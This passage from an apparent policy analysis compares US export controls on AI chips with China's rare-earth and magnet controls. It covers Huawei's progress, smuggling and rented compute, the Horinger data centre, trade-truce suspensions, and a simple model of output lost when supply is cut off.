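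Export controls may speed up Huawei's progress. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia chips have to do the same for Huawei's software, and Epoch AI thinks this could improve Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest. For now, Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Doing more with fewer chips

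Chinese developers have also found ways to use less compute. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says they process many requests together and split the work of answering them among different machines. Z.AI says its 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.4, matches models three or four times its size.

It is hard to tell how much of this is real efficiency, partly because companies may hide which chips they use. DeepSeek has said it trained its models only on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, pointed out in testimony to Congress that admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to a breach of American law.

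Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. A company that does this needs less compute because it relies on training that an American company has already done. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, which is one reason Z.AI's next large model is late.

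American developers can also copy efficient methods, and they have more chips to use them on. Efficiency therefore helps Chinese companies reach a given level of ability sooner, but it does not necessarily close the gap with the leaders.

### How far behind Chinese companies are

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted its cooling units on satellite images, estimated how much power its computers could use, and worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

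The gap between Huawei's Horinger site and the largest AI data center will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If the projection and the trend both held, Horinger would have about 2% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

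Horinger is still big enough to train a powerful model. At 30% of their top speed, 81,000 H100s would take about seven weeks to complete 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Ascend chips would probably take longer because their software is worse. The controls have made training large models slower and more expensive for China, but have not stopped it.

Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap in chips is much larger, with Epoch AI putting Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia. Smuggled and rented chips, efficient methods and distillation probably explain much of the difference.

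### What the controls cost each side

The H20 restriction that began in April 2025 reduced Nvidia's total revenue only slightly, though the company faced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, with none in China. Its revenue from data-centre chips fell only 1%, to $33.8 billion, so sales of its other data-centre chips must have grown by about $3.7 billion. Other customers wanted nearly every chip Nvidia could make, and losing the H20 sales would matter more if supply exceeded demand.

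By Epoch AI's count, Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the restriction and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $82,000 for each. An H100 cost $34,000. The comparison slightly understates the value of the H20, whose strength is its fast memory, but it shows how much a legal chip with limited performance can cost per unit of compute.

American controls may also explain the extra research spending that Clayton and colleagues found among Chinese companies. The timing fits, but Beijing was already subsidising the industry, and the AI boom would have encouraged investment anyway. More spending also does not necessarily lead to better chips.

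### Chips for rare earths

Washington has twice relaxed chip-related controls during disputes over rare earths. It first did so in July 2025, when it lifted the H20 restriction after three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming chip sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis. Reuters Breakingviews columnist Robyn Mak, writing in The Sun Malaysia, also describes the move as an exchange for rare earths. Nvidia wanted the restriction lifted too, so rare earths may not have been the only reason. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20 itself, so the concession produced few sales.

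The second case is clearer. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliate rule, which extended its blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later Beijing announced its October rare-earth controls. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. The affiliate rule had been in force for six weeks. Beijing won the suspension largely by threatening controls that had not yet taken effect.

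Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The two governments extended them to 10 January 2027 after an eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington in September, described in Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), appeared on 9 November, the day Beijing announced its own extension.

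But Washington has kept adding controls. Its rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting left chip controls unresolved, and by early December Beijing had not responded by bringing back its October 2025 measures.

The US decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China was a different kind of concession, because the government asked for a 25% fee. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has since stopped selling them under licence, so China probably received far fewer than three million.

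### Does bargaining end controls sooner than substitution?

| Control | Start | What has weakened it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on leading AI chips | October 2022 | Smuggling and renting | Large-scale smuggling by early 2024 |
| Limits on HBM | December 2024 | Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese production | Stockpiles delayed the effect by about two years |
| H20 licences | April 2025 | A deal linked to rare earths | Three months |
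| Affiliate rule | September 2025 | The Busan truce | Six weeks |
| Ban on EUV machines | Never allowed | Nothing so far | Chinese machines unlikely before 2030 |

Bargaining has ended some controls within weeks or months, but substitution has not yet ended any control on leading AI hardware. However, the two controls that Washington gave up were new, and one covered the H20, a weak chip. The older bans on leading chips and EUV machines have survived every round of talks.

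Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that chip controls will outlast China's leverage over rare earths. In Camba's view, other countries can build refineries once prices are high enough, whereas each new generation of American chips puts Chinese companies behind again. The evidence on Huawei supports the claim about chips. The claim about refineries is more doubtful, since other countries will probably need over a decade to replace China's refineries and magnet plants. Camba also relies on the CNAS estimate to conclude that smuggling is too small to make up for China's chip shortage, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips were about a third of China's compute.

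Camba's comparison also assumes that both governments enforce their controls in full, and neither has. Camba concedes that Beijing used threats to win the pause in the affiliate rule. Even if American chip controls could outlast China's rare-earth controls, Washington might give some of them up while American factories still need Chinese magnets.

A government can reimpose a control it gave up in negotiations. The affiliate rule, for example, will come back into force after 10 January 2027 unless Washington extends the suspension again. Substitution is harder to reverse, because once CXMT can make enough good HBM, renewed American limits on foreign memory will have little effect.

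## Which lessons from neodymium carry over to AI chips?

Two lessons from neodymium carry over well to AI chips. Other producers need years to replace a dominant supplier, even when they know how its process works. Governments also often suspend new controls in return for concessions. Lessons about stockpiles and prices carry over badly.

### The six conditions compared

| Condition | Magnets | AI chips | Does the lesson carry over? |
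|---|---|---|---|
| Share | China refines about 85% of magnet rare earths and makes 94% of the magnets | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic, and ASML all the EUV machines | Yes for supply, but chip controls need several governments |
| Substitutes | Magnets with less dysprosium, motors without magnets | Older chips in larger numbers, rented chips, more efficient models | Partly |
| Stocks | Oxides keep their value, and carmakers hold from a few weeks' to a year's supply | Chips lose value quickly, and few are spare | No |
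| Replacement time | Five or six years for a refinery, over a decade for the whole chain | Four to five years for a TSMC fab abroad, and beyond 2030 for a Chinese rival to Nvidia | Yes |
| Enforceability | Strong at Chinese ports, weak abroad | Weak against smuggling, and rented chips were mostly legal until November 2026 | Partly |
| Retaliation | Washington can withhold chips and design software | Beijing can withhold magnets and yttrium | Yes |

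Chip controls are harder to enforce than magnet controls because Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Carmakers cannot rent magnets, and the nearest equivalent is to buy a Chinese motor with the magnet already inside, which China's April 2025 rule does not restrict.

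Neodymium refineries and the most advanced chipmaking machines take similar amounts of time to replace, but for different reasons. A new refinery takes time because it needs equipment, money and experienced staff, though its chemistry has been known for decades. A Chinese rival to ASML has to develop an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML has ever sold.

### How much output would a cut-off cost?

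A simple model shows which conditions matter most when supply stops:

output lost = (share cut off − share replaced at once) × replacement time − stock

Time and stock are in months, and the result is in months of normal use. Suppose China stops exporting magnets and foreign buyers lose 90% of their supply. They immediately replace a third of that, or 30% of their normal use, through other suppliers and thriftier designs. Other producers need 48 months to supply the rest, and buyers hold six months of stock. The loss is

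(0.9 − 0.3) × 48 − 6 = 22.8 months of normal use.

Suppose Taiwan's fabs stop, buyers lose 90% of their advanced logic chips, and Samsung and Intel immediately replace 10% of normal use. If buyers hold two months of stock and replacement takes 54 months, about as long as TSMC needed to bring its first Arizona fab into volume production, the loss is (0.9 − 0.1) × 54 − 2 = 41.2 months of normal use. These values are illustrative, so the effect of changing one of them is more useful than the results themselves.

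| Change | Magnets: months lost | Chips: months lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 41.2 |
| Replacement takes half as long | 8.4 | 19.6 |
| Buyers replace twice as much at once | 8.4 | 35.8 |
| Buyers hold twice as much stock | 16.8 | 39.2 |
| Share cut off is 70% instead of 90% | 13.2 | 30.4 |

Replacement time matters most because it multiplies the whole gap, and it is also very uncertain. If other countries needed ten years to replace China's magnet supply, the loss would rise from 22.8 to 66 months.

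For magnets, doubling immediate substitution helps as much as halving the replacement time. But even the starting value of 30% for immediate substitution is generous. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* credits Japan's policies after 2010 with a 30% cut in rare-earth demand, though the cut took years and may have been a target rather than a result.

Stocks are the easiest value for a government to change. Each extra month of stock reduces the magnet loss by a month, while shortening the replacement time by a month reduces it by only 0.6 months. Adding a one-year reserve to the six months of stock would reduce the loss to 10.8 months. A reserve of chips would reduce losses in the same way, but the chips would be out of date by the time anyone needed them.

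The model overestimates the loss because it treats new producers as supplying nothing until the replacement time ends. If their output rose steadily over that time, the average gap would be half as large, and the magnet loss would be 0.5 × 28.8 − 6 = 8.4 months.

It also assumes that all buyers share their stocks. In the spring of 2025 buyers missed only about 1.5 months of magnet deliveries, so six months of shared stock should have kept every factory running. But some European plants closed, and Suzuki stopped making some models, according to Fortune (2025). Hyundai and its affiliate Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars, according to Camba, but a parts maker in Germany that has run out can't use it.

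### What growth changes

The loss model counts missing deliveries, which is what matters to a factory that needs magnets every week. Owners of finished turbines and chips are better off because their machines keep running. For them a cut-off stops growth, so the damage depends on how fast they would have grown:

share of expected size = 1 / (yearly growth factor)^(years without supply)

After a year without supply, a turbine fleet that would have grown 10% is 91% (1/1.1) of its expected size, while a stock of chips that would have doubled is half its expected size.

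The contrast between wind power and AI compute is even larger in actual growth rates. The world added 165 GW of wind power in 2025, for a total of 1,299 GW (Global Wind Energy Council, 2026), which is growth of about 15%, ignoring retired turbines. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, slower than in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

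| Installed stock | Normal yearly growth | After one year without supply | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example turbine fleet | 10% | 91% | 83% |
| World wind capacity | 15% | 87% | 76% |
| Example chip stock | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| World AI compute | 160% | 38% | 15% |

At these rates, the world's AI compute would be half its expected size in less than nine months, and its wind capacity in about five years.

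A Chinese magnet ban would have a much smaller effect on wind power. Asia, led by China and India, installed 131 of the 165 GW, and China would be unlikely to cut off its own turbine makers. If 40% of turbines in the rest of the world have magnet generators, a year without magnets would have reduced installations there by about 14 GW, or 1% of world capacity.

Fast growth also makes the damage fade sooner once supply returns. Suppose a stock of 100 chips would have doubled each year to 200, 400 and 800, but a cut-off keeps it at 100 for the first year. If buyers then receive the 200 and 400 new chips they would have received anyway, their stock rises from 50% of the expected number after the first year to 75% after the second and 88% after the third. A turbine fleet growing at 10% a year would only recover from 91% to about 92% over the same period. Chip controls therefore have to stay in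 place to keep their effect. If a government lifts one after a year, most of the effect disappears within a few years, because each year's new chips outnumber all the old ones.

A stoppage in Taiwan would hold back every AI company and might not change their ranking much, whereas a refused licence holds back one country while its rivals keep growing. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9% of the world's compute. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would increase that total by about 47%. If China got no other chips and the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, China's share would fall to about 5%, even though Huawei would have nearly doubled the number of chips it made.

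### Would chip controls outlast rare-earth controls?

Alvin Camba, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, compares the two kinds of control on five dimensions: durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability. Camba finds the American controls stronger on all five and concludes that China's leverage will run out while America's grows.

Camba argues that a rare-earth restriction hurts most at the start, because the high prices persuade governments and investors to build alternatives. Japan did this after 2010, and Europe replaced most of its Russian energy imports in less than two years. But Europe could buy gas from other exporters, whereas nobody outside China produced separated dysprosium until May 2025. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at over 90% in 2023 and 85% in 2025, and projects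 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Camba is right that China's leverage is shrinking, but with 70% of refining it would still have a lot of leverage in 2035.

Replaceability depends on how hard it is to make the good elsewhere. Camba points out that Western chemists developed solvent extraction decades ago, and cites America's wartime synthetic rubber programme and its development of Covid vaccines as evidence that governments can act fast. Although the methods are old, replacement is slow. The IEA notes that even after the machines arrive, engineers need time to adjust the process until the product passes certification.

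Basic chemicals can run short too. The war in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies, and in May 2026 China restricted exports of sulphuric acid, which refineries use to process rare earths. The IEA reports that acid then became the largest cost in processing some minerals. Rubber and vaccine makers also had a government ready to buy their output. MP Materials now has such a buyer, but most rare-earth projects do not.

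Camba's claim that China cannot aim its controls precisely does not fit the evidence. Camba argues that a ban raises prices inside China and hurts its own magnet makers, as when the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide rose about 40% there by August 2025. But the April controls did not cover neodymium or praseodymium. They did cover dysprosium and terbium, which are now cheaper inside China than abroad, and this has given Chinese magnet makers an advantage.

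Seven weeks before making that argument, Camba (2025) wrote in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* that case-by-case licensing lets officials delay or refuse supplies without declaring an embargo. This account has held up better than the later one. In 2026 China cut magnet exports to Japan while keeping up those to most other countries. In February it also barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies and restricted foreign firms from supplying them. The Rhodium Group finds that Beijing has applied its rules on foreign firms only to a limited extent, partly because the commerce ministry lacks qualified staff to check how buyers use the goods. Beijing can therefore choose precisely who receives its direct exports, but it cannot yet control as precisely where the goods go once they are abroad.

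The 2025 article also said that stockpiles could not solve the problem, whereas the 2026 article lists them as a buffer. Stockpiles seem able to buffer a short restriction but not to solve the problem if a restriction lasts years.

Camba's case for chips is strongest on feedback. Each rare-earth restriction brings more public money for mines and refineries elsewhere, and the Trump administration has bought stakes in several mineral companies. Advanced economies committed around $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, over four times as much as in 2023, though the IEA notes that governments have paid out much less than they promised. Chips, meanwhile, keep improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), a study of 500 machines built since 2019, found that performance had doubled every nine months.

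Camba attributes this improvement partly to Chinese purchases paying for the next generation of American chips. This explanation is weak. When Nvidia lost its H20 sales to China in 2025, its data-centre chip revenue fell only 1%, because other customers bought more.

Camba expects the cost of cleaning up pollution to erode China's price advantage. This may happen, but refineries elsewhere still cost about 50% more to run than China's. Camba is right that America can afford its chip controls for a long time because its technology companies and investors are so rich. But Washington has granted exemptions for reasons largely unrelated to cost, including pressure from Nvidia and America's need for Chinese magnets.

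Camba counts the H200 exemption as a strength, since Chinese companies that buy American chips remain dependent on them. But if both refusing and selling chips count as leverage, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the controls had weakened. Camba allows that allied cooperation could break down and China could recover some ground, but expects this to be temporary.

### Upstream and downstream

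The Carnegie Endowment made a more cautious comparison in *Rocks vs. Chips*, published two months before the April 2025 controls. China's leverage is upstream, in materials that go into many products, and America's is downstream, in finished technology and the knowledge behind it. The paper argues that the outcome depends on how well each side enforces its rules, how much time it gives its targets to adjust, and whether other countries cooperate. It reaches no general conclusion about which kind of leverage is stronger.

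China has one clear advantage as the upstream supplier, because chip factories need yttrium and magnets but rare-earth refineries do not need AI chips. A Chinese rare-earth ban can therefore damage the chip production that gives the United States its leverage. The IEA estimates that full Chinese controls on rare earths would put over $350 billion a year of data-centre equipment at risk outside China.

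Raw materials are generic, so they are hard to trace once they leave the country that exports them. American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025 despite a Chinese ban. China's strength in rare earths lies in refining and magnet making more than in the ore itself. A finished magnet is harder to replace than the ore it came from, which makes it more like a chip.

Carnegie's point about time also matters for chips, because Washington announced its controls piece by piece, which allowed Chinese companies to stockpile before each one began. For example, suppose American controls cut off 90% of China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), smugglers replace 10% of normal use at once, and Chinese memory makers need 60 months to catch up. Without stocks, the loss would be 0.8 × 60 = 48 months of normal use. Two years of stocks, roughly how long China's stockpile delayed the effect, would reduce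 the loss to 24 months.

China gave much less warning in April 2025, when its licensing rule took effect the day it was announced. Carnegie had expected the mineral bans in force in February to raise prices without causing mass disruption, and it was right about gallium. It had also warned that restrictions on rare-earth magnets would be the most worrying, because no supply chain outside China could fill the gap.

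Both governments need cooperation from abroad. Washington needs its allies to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, and Beijing needs foreign companies to obey its resale bans. Japan makes chipmaking equipment as well as magnets, so Chinese pressure on Japan could also weaken American chip controls, but there is no sign so far that it has.

### The case that China has the stronger hand

Several writers disagree with Camba. *Rare earths are China's trump card*, a 2025 opinion article in the Qatari newspaper Gulf Times, argues that decades of industrial experience make China's lead hard to copy. It counts more than 25,000 Chinese rare-earth patents between 1950 and 2018, more than twice the American total. It also expects new chokepoints to appear as technology changes. Quantum computing, for example, increasingly uses rare isotopes such as ytterbium-171. American chip controls, by contrast,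 are full of loopholes and encourage companies like Huawei. In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

Chatham House's *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy* (2025) warned that China's export controls could give it a crucial advantage in the long-term competition for military and technological supremacy. Powell's *The strategic power of materials is rising* went further and predicted that key American industries would come to a halt without Chinese exports or Chinese-approved suppliers. That prediction now looks exaggerated. American carmakers lost production in 2025, but most kept running, and the United States has begun to separate and process its own rare earths.

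An article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) makes a stronger argument from the truce that Trump and Xi agreed in Busan. Beijing won tariff relief by suspending its October measures, most of which had not taken effect, and kept the April licences, which were the source of its leverage. It also suspended its gallium ban, but it gave up much less than it kept. Washington also suspended its affiliate rule.

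Events in November 2026 are harder to reconcile with this view. Washington extended its controls to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Beijing said the rules violated the two presidents' understandings. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire, but it extended the suspension on 24 November, several days before the deadline. The Straits Times quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, as saying that Beijing was being patient and still had many options.

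Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a fight before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Beijing's threat did not stop Washington from adding an important control, and Beijing has chosen not to carry out the threat for now. The threat may still be credible, since Beijing may be saving it for something worse. The licences Beijing already requires also remain a source of pressure.

The Gulf Times article recommends selling China more American technology to give Beijing a reason to keep exporting rare earths. Washington tried this on a small scale when it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025. Beijing restricted imports of the chip and, less than three months later, announced its widest rare-earth controls. This does not support the recommendation, though it is not a clean test because the affiliate rule had angered Beijing in between.

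### Where the comparison fails

Neodymium oxide is a commodity, while an AI chip is a designed product that improves every year. A refinery that takes ten years to build can still make the oxide buyers want, but a chipmaker that takes five years to match today's best chip will be competing with chips five years newer. If performance per dollar keeps rising by about 60% a year, those chips will offer roughly ten times as much compute for the same money. This is the best reason to expect chip controls to last longer than rare-earth controls. It does not apply in the same way to Taiwan's chip supply, because Samsung and Intel are already close to the leading edge.

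China also controls its rare-earth exports alone, whereas chip controls depend on a coalition. Beijing can suddenly change its licensing policy for one customer or for all of them. Washington has to persuade or threaten the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to close gaps in the chip controls. But US policy can still change suddenly, because Washington can license Nvidia's chips for China without its allies' approval.

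Price and profit may be the most important difference between rare earths and AI chips. Worldwide rare-earth sales were about $6.4 billion in 2024, so China loses little income by holding some back, and few Chinese companies are rich enough to object. Low profits also discourage competitors, which is why MP Materials needed a government guarantee. AI chips earn enormous profits, which pay for competition such as Google's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of these at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. TSMC also had the money to start building factories abroad years before any cutoff of Taiwan.

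The same profits make chip controls harder to maintain. Smugglers can earn millions from a single scheme, and Nvidia has a strong reason to lobby for exemptions. In November 2026, President Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after new chip curbs and a week of uncertainty about his future. Huang is one of the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would see Huang's return as "a huge victory".
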